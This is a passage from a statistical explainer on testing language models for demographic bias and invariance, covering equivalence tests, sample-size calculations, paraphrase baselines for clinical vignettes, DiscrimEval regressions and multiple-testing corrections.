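Although the procedure runs two tests at 5%, the chance of a false pass is still at most 5%, because the model passes only if both tests reject. If the true change is at or above +ε, a pass requires the test against +ε to reject wrongly, which happens at most 5% of the time. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the general argument that the probability of both tests rejecting can't exceed each test's own probability of rejecting. The procedure therefore has 95% confidence in the sense used for zero-failure tests, even though it uses a 90% interval.

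The next table shows how the two kinds of test can disagree, using invented results and a margin of 0.02.

| 90% interval for the average change | Difference test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| −0.004 to 0.006 | no difference found | pass |
| 0.003 to 0.013 | difference found | pass |
| −0.015 to 0.045 | no difference found | fail |
| 0.025 to 0.045 | difference found | fail |

The third row is the most likely to mislead, because a report that mentions only the difference test would present it as good news. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a study of demographic bias in language models' decisions, avoids this by setting a margin of 0.067 ranking positions before analyzing the data. For hiring, the data ruled out a penalty of more than 0.052 positions, which is within the margin. For lending and medical triage, the data ruled out only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232 positions,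 respectively, so the study neither detected nor excluded a penalty as large as the margin in those two areas.

### How many pairs an equivalence test needs

The idea of reversing the hypotheses predates language models. Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests*, describe earlier tests of image-processing software whose null hypothesis was that the program was faulty. They agree that letting a faulty program pass is the worse error, but criticize the earlier work for leaving the rate of false alarms uncontrolled. A tester can control this rate with a large enough sample.

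Suppose a tester scores each answer between 0 and 1, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.1. The margin is 0.02, the permitted chance of a false pass is 5%, and the tester wants a model with no average change to pass 90% of the time. The number of pairs is

n = (s/ε)² × (1.645 + 1.645)² = (0.1/0.02)² × 10.82 ≈ 271

The first 1.645 limits false passes to 5%. The second sets the chance of passing at 90%, because a normally distributed estimate falls within 1.645 standard errors of its true value 90% of the time. With 271 pairs, the standard error is 0.1/√271 = 0.0061, so the 90% interval extends 0.01 to either side of the observed average. The interval fits inside the margin whenever the observed average is within 0.01 of zero, which happens 90% of the time if the true average change is zero.

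A model with a small but acceptable change needs a larger test to have the same chance of passing:

| True average change | Pairs for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 271 |
| 0.005 | 381 |
| 0.010 | 857 |
| 0.015 | 3,426 |

A developer can no longer pass by collecting too little data. With fewer than about 68 pairs, the interval is too wide to fit within the margin, so the model fails even if the observed average change is zero. By contrast, a difference test on 20 such pairs would pass a model with a true change of 0.03 about three-quarters of the time.

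The standard deviation has to be estimated from a pilot test, and it includes the randomness of the sampled answers. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces the variation from sampling. But ten answers to one prompt don't count as ten pairs, for the same reason that many edits of one tweet don't count as many tweets.

Opposite changes can still cancel in the average. The tester can guard against this by testing each topic separately or by counting the pairs whose difference exceeds a tolerance.

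### Choosing a margin for text

The calculation needs a margin, and for text there is rarely an obvious one, so many researchers use a convention. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), which compares exam questions written by language models with real ones, uses 0.2 standard deviations because smaller differences conventionally count as trivial. It rejects a margin of 0.1 partly because that would require impractically large samples. Halving a margin does quadruple the number of pairs, from 271 to 1,083 in the example above, but the number of pairs a test needs has no bearing on how much harm a difference does.

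A margin in standard deviations also lets a model whose scores vary more show a larger average change and still pass. The DeepTest rule for steering networks had the same flaw, because it allowed less accurate networks larger deviations.

Other margins relate somewhat to what the score means. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) allows 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) allows 5 percentage points on a measure where the groups of models it compares differ by 30 to 48 points. Both papers also report results for other margins, which is good practice because a small change in the margin can change the verdict. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a comparison of language-model designs, five of ten pairs of models were equivalent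 at a margin of 0.02 and all ten at 0.03.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the smallest margin that the data would satisfy instead of choosing one. In the example with 271 pairs, an observed average change of 0.004 would give a margin of 0.004 + 0.010 = 0.014. Readers can compare this figure with their own limit, but it does not by itself count as a pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds, which rule out larger effects but do not establish that smaller ones are negligible.

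That decision depends on what should stay the same. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, published in October, propose a definition for free text. Let x and x′ be two prompts that differ only in a demographic detail, and let H(Y) stand for the task-relevant behavior in answer Y, meaning its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. The model is counterfactually invariant if, for every behavior h,

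Pr( H(Y) = h given x ) ≈ Pr( H(Y) = h given x′ )

Under this definition, names, pronouns and phrasing may differ as long as the advice and tone stay the same. But ≈ doesn't specify how much difference is allowed, and no general procedure extracts H from a text. The researchers therefore use a reward model instead, a network trained on human preferences to score the quality of an answer. If the score depended only on task-relevant behavior, an invariant model would get the same distribution of scores for both prompts.

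Equal scores are not enough to show invariance, because a friendly answer that omits a fact and a condescending answer that includes it can get the same score.

The reward model can also be biased. Demir and colleagues had one score the same answer twice, changing only the person described in the prompt. The score was on average 0.243 higher when the prompt described a white person rather than a Black person, and 0.236 higher for a man than for a woman. With a margin of 0.1 on this scale, a language model that gave everyone identical answers would fail the test, while a model that gave women answers 0.236 better than men's would appear to treat both equally.

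To reduce this problem, the researchers score both sets of answers under the same prompt, swapping words such as "she" and "he" where necessary. Any fixed bonus that the reward model gives a prompt then applies to both sets and cancels. The units are still hard to interpret, because a reward model's training doesn't fix how much harm a difference of 0.1 represents.

For decisions with clear consequences, it is better to test a specific part of H. In John's case, a tester could record whether each answer suggests cholesterol-lowering drugs, then compare the rates under two names. A margin of 5 percentage points means that the number of patients who get the suggestion would differ between the names by at most 50 in every 1,000. If about half the answers suggest drugs, showing equivalence for this one prompt with the same error rates as before takes about 2,165 answers under each name. Spreading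 the answers over many patients would support a broader claim.

A list of specific behaviors can miss others. One of the training methods that Demir and colleagues tried produced a model that did well on fairness tests with fixed answer choices but inserted short demographic phrases into its free-text answers. A general quality score is therefore still a useful additional check if the tester knows how it responds to differences that matter.

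To set the margin, one can edit some answers to contain a known fault, such as a missing warning, measure how far the score drops, and choose a margin well below that drop. If the test can't reliably detect the planted faults, it needs more data or a better score. In a check of this kind, the method in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* reliably recovered planted effects of 0.25 or more, but not effects as small as the ones in dispute.

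## Clinical questions: separating an attribute's effect from general sensitivity to wording

If a tester changes a patient from male to female and the model's diagnosis changes too, the model may have responded to the patient's gender or merely to the different wording, and comparing the outputs can't show which. *Compared to What?* (May 2026) describes how to distinguish the two by making a second, harmless edit to the same text and checking how often that also changes the answer.

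The researchers first tried this on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical exam questions, leaving out any where gender matters clinically. They swapped all the gendered terms in each question and, separately, had a language model paraphrase one sentence. They tested two models that their developer had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained on its outputs.

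| Model | Answers flipped by gender swap | Answers flipped by paraphrase | p-value for the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

Paraphrasing flipped almost as many of the smaller model's answers as swapping gender did, so the 14.9% flip rate for gender swaps, seen alone, would probably be mistaken for evidence of gender bias. The paper's abstract gives only this model's figures. The larger model's answers did flip significantly more often after a gender swap than after a paraphrase. The p-values imply a 90% confidence interval for this excess of roughly −1.4 to 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 0.1 to 2.7 for the larger. Both models could therefore have the same small gender effect.

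### An edit changes the attribute and the wording together

A tester can't change a patient's gender in a prompt without changing words. Replacing "he" with "she", writing "female patient" at the top and using a woman's name all make the same change to the patient, but a model may respond differently to each. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a treatment comes in several versions, and they call the assumption that all versions have the same effect "treatment variation irrelevance". This assumption often fails for language models, so a changed answer after a gender swap mixes the effect of gender with the effect of the particular words.

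Drug trials separate a drug's effect from the effect of taking a pill by giving the comparison group a placebo. A paraphrase serves the same purpose here, because it changes the wording of the question without changing any details about the patient.

The paraphrase has to be about as large as the edit. When paraphrases of 100 patient descriptions changed 5% of the tokens, the model Llama-3.1-8B changed its advice on self-care at home in 6% of cases. When they changed 60% of the tokens, it did so in 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavy paraphrase would make the swap look harmless. The researchers therefore matched each paraphrase to its edit:

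1. They counted the tokens that the edit inserted, deleted or replaced, and divided by the length of the original.
2. They asked GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changed the same share of tokens, to within 0.5 percentage points, and allowed it 50 attempts.
3. If no attempt came close enough, they kept the closest one that changed less than the edit did.

For example, in a 58-token question about arms that hurt after sneezing, the gender swap changes one token, and the matching paraphrase replaces "somewhat" with "fairly".

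### The paired test

Each original prompt x now has two altered copies, the targeted edit x′ and the paraphrase x″. For each vignette (a short description of a patient), the tester calculates

Δ = d(x, x′) − d(x, x″)

where d measures how far the model's answer probabilities differ between two prompts. The researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, among other measures. If the edit has no more effect than the paraphrase, Δ should average zero or less. With n vignettes, the test statistic is

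t = (average Δ) / (s/√n)

where s is the standard deviation of Δ. A large positive t is evidence that the attribute matters beyond its wording. Because both distances start from the same vignette, the test allows for the fact that some cases are close calls and flip easily.

A flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so its p-value needs a different calculation. The researchers resampled the vignettes with replacement 1,000 times, keeping each vignette's edit and paraphrase together. The p-value is the share of samples in which the edit flipped no more answers than the paraphrase did.

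### Reanalyzing MedPerturb

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared language models with 36 medical students. In 100 of the vignettes, they swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or added either uncertain phrases such as "sort of" or colorful ones such as "wow". The models and students then answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient should come in for a visit, and whether the patient needed resources such as a lab test. The researchers concluded that gender and style influenced the models more than they influenced the students.

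They based this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original vignette predicts the answer to the edited one. A low value is supposed to indicate unstable decisions, but it can also mean that nearly all the answers are the same. If a model says "yes" 99% of the time, the mutual information can't exceed 0.056 (using natural logarithms) even if no edit ever changes an answer. For evenly split answers, the maximum is 0.693. The models' answers about home care and resources were more one-sided than the students', which may explain part of the gap.

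*Compared to What?* added matched paraphrases and retested two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Combining four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change gave 120 tests. After a correction for multiple testing, five were significant, all for colorful language on the smaller model. The largest effect was on the home care question, where colorful language flipped answers 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did. No gender edit had a significant effect on either model.

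These results don't show that gender had no effect. Showing that would take an equivalence test, and 100 vignettes are too few to rule out effects of a worrying size. Suppose the paraphrases flipped no answers and the gender swap flipped five. About 0.6% of the resampled datasets would contain none of those five vignettes, so p would be 0.006, above the corrected threshold of about 0.004. The flip-rate test therefore needs at least six extra flips in 100 to detect an effect.

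Matching succeeded for 98% of the gender edits but was less reliable for the style edits, which often rewrote more than half of a vignette. Many of the paraphrases matched to style edits changed too little, which makes the edits look more influential. This can't explain the lack of gender effects, but it may have exaggerated the effect of colorful language.

### Repeated sampling as a baseline

A simpler baseline is to send the same prompt again and count how often the answer changes. The researchers drew ten answers to each prompt and tested whether answers to the edited vignettes differed from answers to the originals by more than chance. Each row below covers six combinations of question and model.

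| Edit | Exceeded sampling noise | Of these, also exceeded paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Gender removed | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Uncertain language | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Colorful language | 6 of 6 | 2 |
| All edits | 14 of 24 | 2 |

Repeated sampling alone would thus have suggested 14 effects, of which 12 did not stand out from the effects of paraphrasing. Some of those 12 may still be real, because the paraphrase test uses different data and is more demanding. The researchers don't try to determine how much of the drop from 14 to 2 comes from these differences.

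Testers need to know the repeat rate, which is how often decisions differ when the same input is run again, to interpret any flip rate. The repeat rate varies too much to borrow from another study. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases. Its decisions differed between runs in 8.7% of comparisons overall, from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Turning off random sampling eliminated the differences in three of four models the researchers ran themselves. Decisions from a model hosted by an outside company still differed in 2.3% of comparisons.

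A flip rate no higher than the repeat rate isn't evidence of fairness, because a real effect adds only its square to the expected flip rate, as with the question about Fisher. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend also testing the direction of the flips. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), a study of emergency triage, shows why. Five models rated the urgency of 9,346 cases based on hospital records, once with the patient as a man and once as a woman. Young and Matthews then repeated the test without the patient's name, age and gender. This should have made the two versions identical, so the remaining flips were probably the models' own variation.

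| Model | Flips after gender swap | Flips with name, age and gender removed | Flips against women per flip against men |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

The last column covers the gender-swap test, where a flip against women means the model rated the woman as less urgent than the man. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped about as often with the gender removed as with it swapped, so its flip rate alone is not evidence of bias. But of roughly 1,120 flips after the swap, about 770 went against women and 360 against men. If gender made no difference, a split that uneven would be practically impossible.

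### Controls and simulations

A test may find few effects because it is too insensitive. As a positive control, *Compared to What?* swaps the patient's gender in the MedPerturb vignettes and asks "Is this patient male?" The swap flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger model's, far more than paraphrasing did, and all five measures detected the effect. The negative control makes the patient a year older and asks the same question. On the smaller model, four of the five measures found no significant effect, and the fifth was barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.046).

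They also simulated edits by adding random noise to the models' real outputs. When the simulated edit had no effect beyond the baseline noise, the tests falsely reported an effect 4.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%. The highest rate for any single test was 7.5%.

These checks show that the method detects very large effects and seldom raises false alarms. In the simulations, the divergences usually detected moderate effects too, but flip rate and mutual information often detected them at rates only slightly above their false alarm rates.

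### Changes below the decision boundary

An experiment on occupations shows what flip rates can miss. The researchers took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, half of them men and half women, and asked the model Qwen3-32B to choose the person's profession. For each answer they recorded the log-odds

L = ln( Pr(professor) / Pr(nurse) )

which is zero when the model finds both equally likely. They then fitted the regression

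L(gender swap) − L(paraphrase) = β · s + error

where s is +1 if the swap made the person a woman and −1 if it made the person a man. Random sensitivity to wording pushes the log-odds up about as often as down, so it mostly averages out of β. A consistent gender effect does not.

The estimate of β was about −0.5, meaning that describing the same person as a woman multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. Yet the gender swaps flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrases did. Most of the log-odds were far from zero, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20. If they followed a normal distribution centered on zero with a standard deviation of 17, a shift of 0.5 would flip the answers for only about 1.2% of biographies.

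| Measure | Gender effect beyond paraphrasing | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.7 percentage points | changes that don't cross the boundary |
| Mutual information | −0.053 | changes when nearly all answers are the same |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1 | the direction of a change |
| Regression coefficient | −0.5 in log-odds | opposite changes that cancel |

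Whether such a shift matters depends on how people use the output. If only the chosen profession counts, the shift affects few people. If an employer ranks candidates by the model's score, a consistent half-point penalty could reorder many candidates with similar scores. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting both flips and changes in the underlying score for a similar reason.

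The regression and the divergences require the model's answer probabilities, which the providers of some closed models don't reveal. A tester can estimate these probabilities by sampling many answers to each prompt, but at a much higher cost.

### Whether the paraphrases are harmless

The researchers acknowledge that no rewording of a clinical vignette is certain to preserve its meaning. A small change can alter the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. Paraphrases that change the meaning cause more flips than wording alone would. This raises the flip rate that the attribute must exceed, so the test may miss real effects. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that read medical images, screened its paraphrases with a judge to reduce this risk, and flip rates still differed 11-fold between models.

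The choice of baseline can also change whether an effect counts as significant. As an alternative to paraphrasing, the researchers added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." Compared with this baseline, uncertain and colorful language had significant effects on both Llama models, but the gender edits still had no significant effect. The added sentence may itself be relevant, since a doctor might reasonably consider whether a patient has help at home.

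### Newer models

All of these figures describe a testing method and the particular models tested, not the models now in use. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 ethical dilemmas in medicine. Newer versions have since replaced all three models. Paraphrasing the prompt flipped fewer than 9% of decisions on average, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. This difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the models ignore wording. Changing more of the words made almost no difference, unlike with Llama-3.1-8B. Reversing the meaning of the key phrases, for example by having the patient prefer the other treatment, flipped far more decisions.

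### Relative and absolute tolerances

A paraphrase baseline leads to a relative tolerance, which limits how far the flip rate for the attribute may exceed the flip rate for paraphrases:

p(gender) − p(paraphrase) ≤ ε

An absolute tolerance limits the flip rate itself, whatever the cause:

p(gender) ≤ τ

The smaller MedQA model would meet a relative tolerance of five percentage points, but it would fail any absolute limit that a hospital is likely to set for diagnoses. Each exam question has one correct answer, so when a paraphrase flips the model's answer, at least one of the two answers is wrong. A flip rate of 14.1% therefore means that at least 7% of the model's answers across the two versions were wrong. Attributing the flips to wording would not protect a patient whose diagnosis changed with the phrasing.

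A relative tolerance can favor the worse model. The larger MedQA model flipped about half as often as the smaller one, but only the larger model had a significant gender effect. Sensitivity to wording can also harm some groups more than others. Gourabathina and colleagues chose their style edits partly because earlier research linked such language to underrepresented patients and poorer care. A model whose answers change with hedging could disadvantage those patients even if explicit mentions of who they are had no effect.

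Medical researchers make a similar distinction when they interpret patient questionnaires. *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* separates the smallest change that exceeds measurement error from the smallest change that matters to patients. The former is

minimally detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

where SEM is the standard error of measurement and √2 appears because a change involves two measurements. Only patients and clinicians can determine the latter, and a precise questionnaire can detect changes that nobody cares about.

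In their triage study, Young and Matthews set a 5% limit in advance and attributed any lower flip rate to random variation. But when they gave Gemini-3-Flash the same 500 cases twice, only 0.4% of its ratings changed, so 5% was far too high an allowance for noise in that model. The limit can't serve as a safety limit either, because they didn't derive it from the harm that a wrong urgency rating causes.

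In their later study of pain treatment, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) report both kinds of comparison. They tested 17 models, some in several configurations, on cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex. Changing the patient's identity altered answers more often than repeating the prompt did, but the median difference was only 0.5 percentage points. For ratings of pain from 0 to 10, they also set an equivalence margin of one point, half the two-point change that patients typically consider important. Every difference in average ratings was within that margin. Because the two-point figure comes from changes within individual patients, they consider the margin generous for differences between groups, and they also report tighter ones. The evidence on opioids was weaker. On the main set of cases, 9 of the 238 differences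 in how often a model offered an opioid could have been larger than 10 percentage points.

A relative tolerance can test whether a model responds to gender itself, preferably with a measure that records the direction of the change. Judging whether the model's answers are stable enough to use requires an absolute tolerance, which should apply to repeated prompts and paraphrases as well as gender swaps. A gender effect that exceeds the baseline also needs an absolute limit, because comparison with the baseline can't determine how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

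## Seventy decisions and many demographic profiles: testing many attributes at once

The clinical tests mostly changed one attribute, the patient's gender. A company that wants a model to help make decisions about people also has to check age, race, religion and more, and every extra test is another chance of a wrong verdict. DiscrimEval, a set of test questions from Anthropic, was an early attempt to cover many attributes and many kinds of decision at once. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used it in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* to test Anthropic's Claude 2.0, which newer models have long since replaced.

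### How DiscrimEval works

The researchers had a language model suggest decisions that people might hand over to an AI system. The model also wrote a question about each decision, with blanks for the person's age, race and gender. "Yes" had to be the better outcome for that person. The researchers read all 96 questions and discarded 26, including any about children or students, because filling in the age could produce phrases such as "a 90-year-old child". The remaining 70 questions cover decisions ranging from approving a mortgage, a work visa or an organ transplant to going on a date.

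Nine ages (20 to 100), three genders and five races make 135 profiles, and 70 × 135 = 9,450 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers recorded L, the log-odds of "yes" over "no", and then fitted a single regression to all the prompts:

L = Xβ + Zu + ε

Xβ contains the average effects of age, gender and race across all decisions. Zu contains each decision's departures from those averages, since age might affect a model's loan and visa decisions differently. The residual is ε. The reference person is a white man aged 60. An attribute's coefficient in β is its discrimination score, and a score of zero means no average difference from the reference person.

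A score of +1 raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%, but raises a 95% chance only to 98%. The same score can therefore mean many changed decisions or very few, so it is hard to set a tolerance in these units.

On average, Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and all four non-white groups over the reference man, and it disfavored people over 60. When the prompts conveyed race and gender only through names, the effects were smaller, and the effect for Black people was no longer significant. The choice of names may explain part of that drop, because human raters matched only 58% of the Black names to the intended race.

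### What pooling gains and hides

Each race appears in 27 prompts per decision, or 1,890 in total, so the estimated effect of race rests on far more data than any single comparison. Let σ be the spread of the log-odds among profiles of one race within a decision, and τ the spread of the true race effect between decisions. With k decisions and m profiles per race, the standard error of the average effect is

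SE = √( (τ² + 2σ²/m) / k )

For example, if σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the standard error with 70 decisions is 0.18 with one profile per race and 0.07 with 27. Adding more profiles can't bring it below 0.06, for the same reason that more edits of the same tweets soon stop helping. The standard error for the effect within one decision is much larger, at 0.27 even with 27 profiles per race.

A precise average can hide harm in individual decisions. If an attribute raises the log-odds by 0.2 in 60 decisions and lowers them by 1.2 in the other ten, the average effect is zero, but in those ten decisions a 50% chance of approval would fall to 23%. The regression also estimates an effect for each decision, but to reduce noise it pulls each estimate toward the average, by about a quarter of the distance with these values of σ and τ. Tamkin and colleagues plotted the effects in each decision for age and for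 Black people. Most effects were in the same direction, so cancellation was probably not a serious problem for those two attributes.

The regression also adds the effects of race and gender without a term for their combination, which the researchers acknowledge is a limitation. If a model favored Black men over white men by 0.5 and white women over Black women by the same amount, the score for Black people would be zero.

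### The same questions on two Llama models

*Compared to What?* put the 70 questions to the two Llama 3.1 models from the clinical tests. The researchers compared the reference man with 14 other profiles, each differing from him in one attribute: two in gender, four in race and eight in age. The baseline was again a paraphrase of matching size.

The raw effects resembled Claude's. On the larger model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, and an age of 100 lowered them by 0.72. But after correction for 14 tests, no profile on either model changed the answers significantly more than paraphrasing did. According to the paper, this doesn't contradict the findings on Claude 2.0, which is a different model.

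It also doesn't show that race has no effect on the Llama models' decisions. Each comparison uses only 70 pairs, and none of the five measures of change distinguishes whether "yes" became more or less likely. Suppose each paraphrase moved the log-odds by 1, half of them up and half down, while the word "Black" moved them up by 1 every time. The changes would be about equally large, so the tests would find no difference, even though only the change of race consistently helped the applicant. The researchers left out the regression that had detected a gender effect in the biographies, because these profiles aren't opposite versions of a single edit. They could still have tested whether the average shift for each profile differed from the average shift for its paraphrases.

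DiscrimEval's regression also treats the effect of age as a straight line, which fits the larger model's answers poorly. Compared with age 60, every younger age had an effect between −0.05 and +0.10, while the effects for older ages fell from −0.20 at 70 to −0.72 at 100. A straight line through these points would put a 20-year-old 0.41 above a 60-year-old, but the measured difference was 0.06.

### Three ways to correct for many tests

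The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one wrong rejection in a set of tests. If none of the attributes has an effect, the rate for m independent difference tests at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95ᵐ, which is 51% for 14 attributes and 92% for 50.

The Bonferroni correction treats an effect as significant only if its p-value is at most α/m, where α is the permitted error rate and m is the number of tests. The chance of at least one wrong rejection can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is at most m × α/m = α. This holds whether or not the tests are independent.

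The Holm procedure gives the same guarantee and never reports fewer effects. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) describes the steps. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

False-discovery-rate control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the reported effects, so it tolerates some false alarms when many effects are real. Testers usually use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They find the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × α/m, then report the effects with the i smallest p-values. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

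The next table applies all three methods to six invented p-values, with α = 0.05.

| Attribute | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | False-discovery limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Race | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Gender | 0.021 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Religion | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Disability | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
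| Marital status | 0.400 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Effects reported | 5 without correction | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The choice of correction matters for the Llama results too. *Compared to What?* lists the smallest p-value across the five measures for each profile. On the larger model, seven of the 14 are below 0.05, and the lowest is 0.007. The Bonferroni limit is 0.05/14 = 0.0036, so no effect is significant under Bonferroni or Holm. None is significant under false-discovery control at 5% either, but at 10% all seven are, because the seventh-smallest p-value is 0.048 and its limit is 7 × 0.10/14 = 0.05. That result is somewhat too lenient, since each p-value is already the lowest of five.

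### Why a stricter threshold can favor the system

In an invariance test that looks for differences, rejecting the null hypothesis means reporting a violation, so a stricter threshold protects the developer and makes real violations harder to detect. In a trial of a drug's benefits, a stricter threshold protects patients, because a wrong rejection makes an ineffective drug appear to work.

A test that detects an effect 80% of the time on its own detects it only 46% of the time after a Bonferroni correction for 14 attributes, and 31% after a correction for 50. A developer could exploit this by adding 49 harmless attributes, such as the day of the week on the application form, which would make a real effect of race much easier to miss.

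Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects. *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), from the European Union's medicines agency (EMEA), calls correction "counterproductive for considerations of safety" when many tests serve to flag possible risks. It adds that a substantial difference in a serious side effect is a concern whatever its p-value. The FDA's 1998 guidance on trial statistics, however, considers corrections appropriate in safety tests but warns that missing a real harm is usually the greater concern.

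Larger samples can restore the lost sensitivity. Rauba and colleagues give a formula for tests of language models in which the number of answers per prompt is proportional to

( (z₁ + z₂) / ω )²

where z₁ is the bell-curve value for the corrected threshold, z₂ the value for the desired chance of detecting an effect, and ω the size of the effect. For a 90% chance of detection, testing 50 attributes takes about twice as many answers per attribute as testing one.

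Another option is to test every attribute at 5% without correction, then retest the flagged ones on fresh data. If none of 50 attributes has an effect, the first round will flag two or three on average, and the chance that any is flagged again in the second round is about 12%. The second test should be larger than the first, because a real effect has to be detected twice.

### When every attribute has to pass

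None of these methods can show that an attribute has little effect. Showing that requires a zero-failure test or an equivalence test. In these tests, wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis means passing a network that should fail, so a stricter threshold protects the public.

Suppose a company will release a model only if it passes separate tests for 50 attributes, each with a permitted violation rate of 0.1% and 95% confidence. It may seem that 50 tests offer 50 chances of a false pass and therefore need a correction. They don't, as a two-line proof shows:

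1. If the claim that all 50 rates are within the limit is false, at least one attribute, i, has a rate above it.
2. Pr(all 50 tests pass) ≤ Pr(test i passes) ≤ 0.05.

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proposed it for products that must meet several standards at once, and remarked that he had not found a method this simple in the quality-control literature. His example is upholstery fabric, which has nine standards for properties such as strength, shrinkage, colorfastness and flammability. The proof doesn't require a joint model of these measurements, and a realistic one would be very difficult to build because some are counts, others are continuous, and some are probably correlated.

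Invariance testers can likewise use a zero-failure test for loan decisions and an equivalence test for written explanations, and still combine the verdicts. They can also reuse the same original inputs for every attribute, as long as the originals are independent of one another. With 2,995 originals and 50 altered copies of each, the model runs 152,745 times, compared with 299,500 if each attribute had its own originals.

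Berger also shows that the method is no stricter than necessary for standards with a single upper or lower limit. In the worst case, a product barely fails one standard but is excellent on all the others, and it has a 5% chance of passing, so relaxing the individual tests would raise the risk of a false pass above 5%. Some statisticians had suggested a similar relaxation for drugs that must succeed on two measures, testing each at 6% or 7%, but the FDA rejects it.

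### Claiming only the attributes that passed

The proof no longer applies if a developer tests 50 attributes and publishes a list of the 42 that pass. According to EMEA, multiple tests raise the error rate when someone can choose the most favorable result. If all 50 violation rates were just above 0.1%, independent tests of 2,995 pairs each would produce 2.5 false passes on average, and the list would contain at least one false claim 92% of the time.

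To keep that chance at 5%, each test may have a false-pass chance of only 0.05/50 = 0.001. The zero-failure formula then gives

n = ln(0.001) / ln(0.999) ≈ 6,905

pairs per attribute instead of 2,995. The number grows slowly from there, and going from 50 attributes to 100 adds only 693 pairs to each test.

The tester can avoid the correction by ranking the attributes in advance, testing them in that order at 95% confidence each, and stopping at the first failure. A false claim gets published only if the first attribute whose rate is too high passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Each test therefore needs only 2,995 pairs. But a failure on the second attribute rules out claims about the 48 after it, even if the model is invariant to all of them. Both EMEA and the FDA accept this method for drug trials.

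Controlling the false discovery rate would also often require fewer pairs than Bonferroni, but it allows an average of 5% of the published claims to be wrong. That may be acceptable for deciding which attributes to study further. It is a poor basis for a safety claim, because someone harmed by a false claim about disability gains nothing from correct claims about age and race.

### The cost to good models

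Requiring every attribute to pass limits false passes but makes false alarms much more common. The FDA gives the example of a drug with an 80% chance of success on each of two independent measures, which has only a 64% chance of succeeding on both. A model with a violation rate of 0.01% for every attribute, a tenth of the limit, passes any one zero-failure test about 74% of the time. But if there are 50 attributes and the tests are independent, it passes all of them with probability 0.74⁵⁰, or about 3 in 10 million. Violations that occur on the same originals for several attributes would raise this probability, but never above 74%.

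Allowing a few violations in a larger sample solves most of the problem. A reliability testing guide from the standards organization ASTM (2022) lists the number of allowed failures, the sample size, the confidence and the failure probability among the quantities that define a test. Every plan in the next table has 95% confidence for a permitted violation rate of 0.1%, and the last two columns assume a true violation rate of 0.01%.

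| Violations allowed per attribute | Approximate pairs per attribute | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 0.00003% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 92% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97.4% | 27% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 99.2% | 66% |
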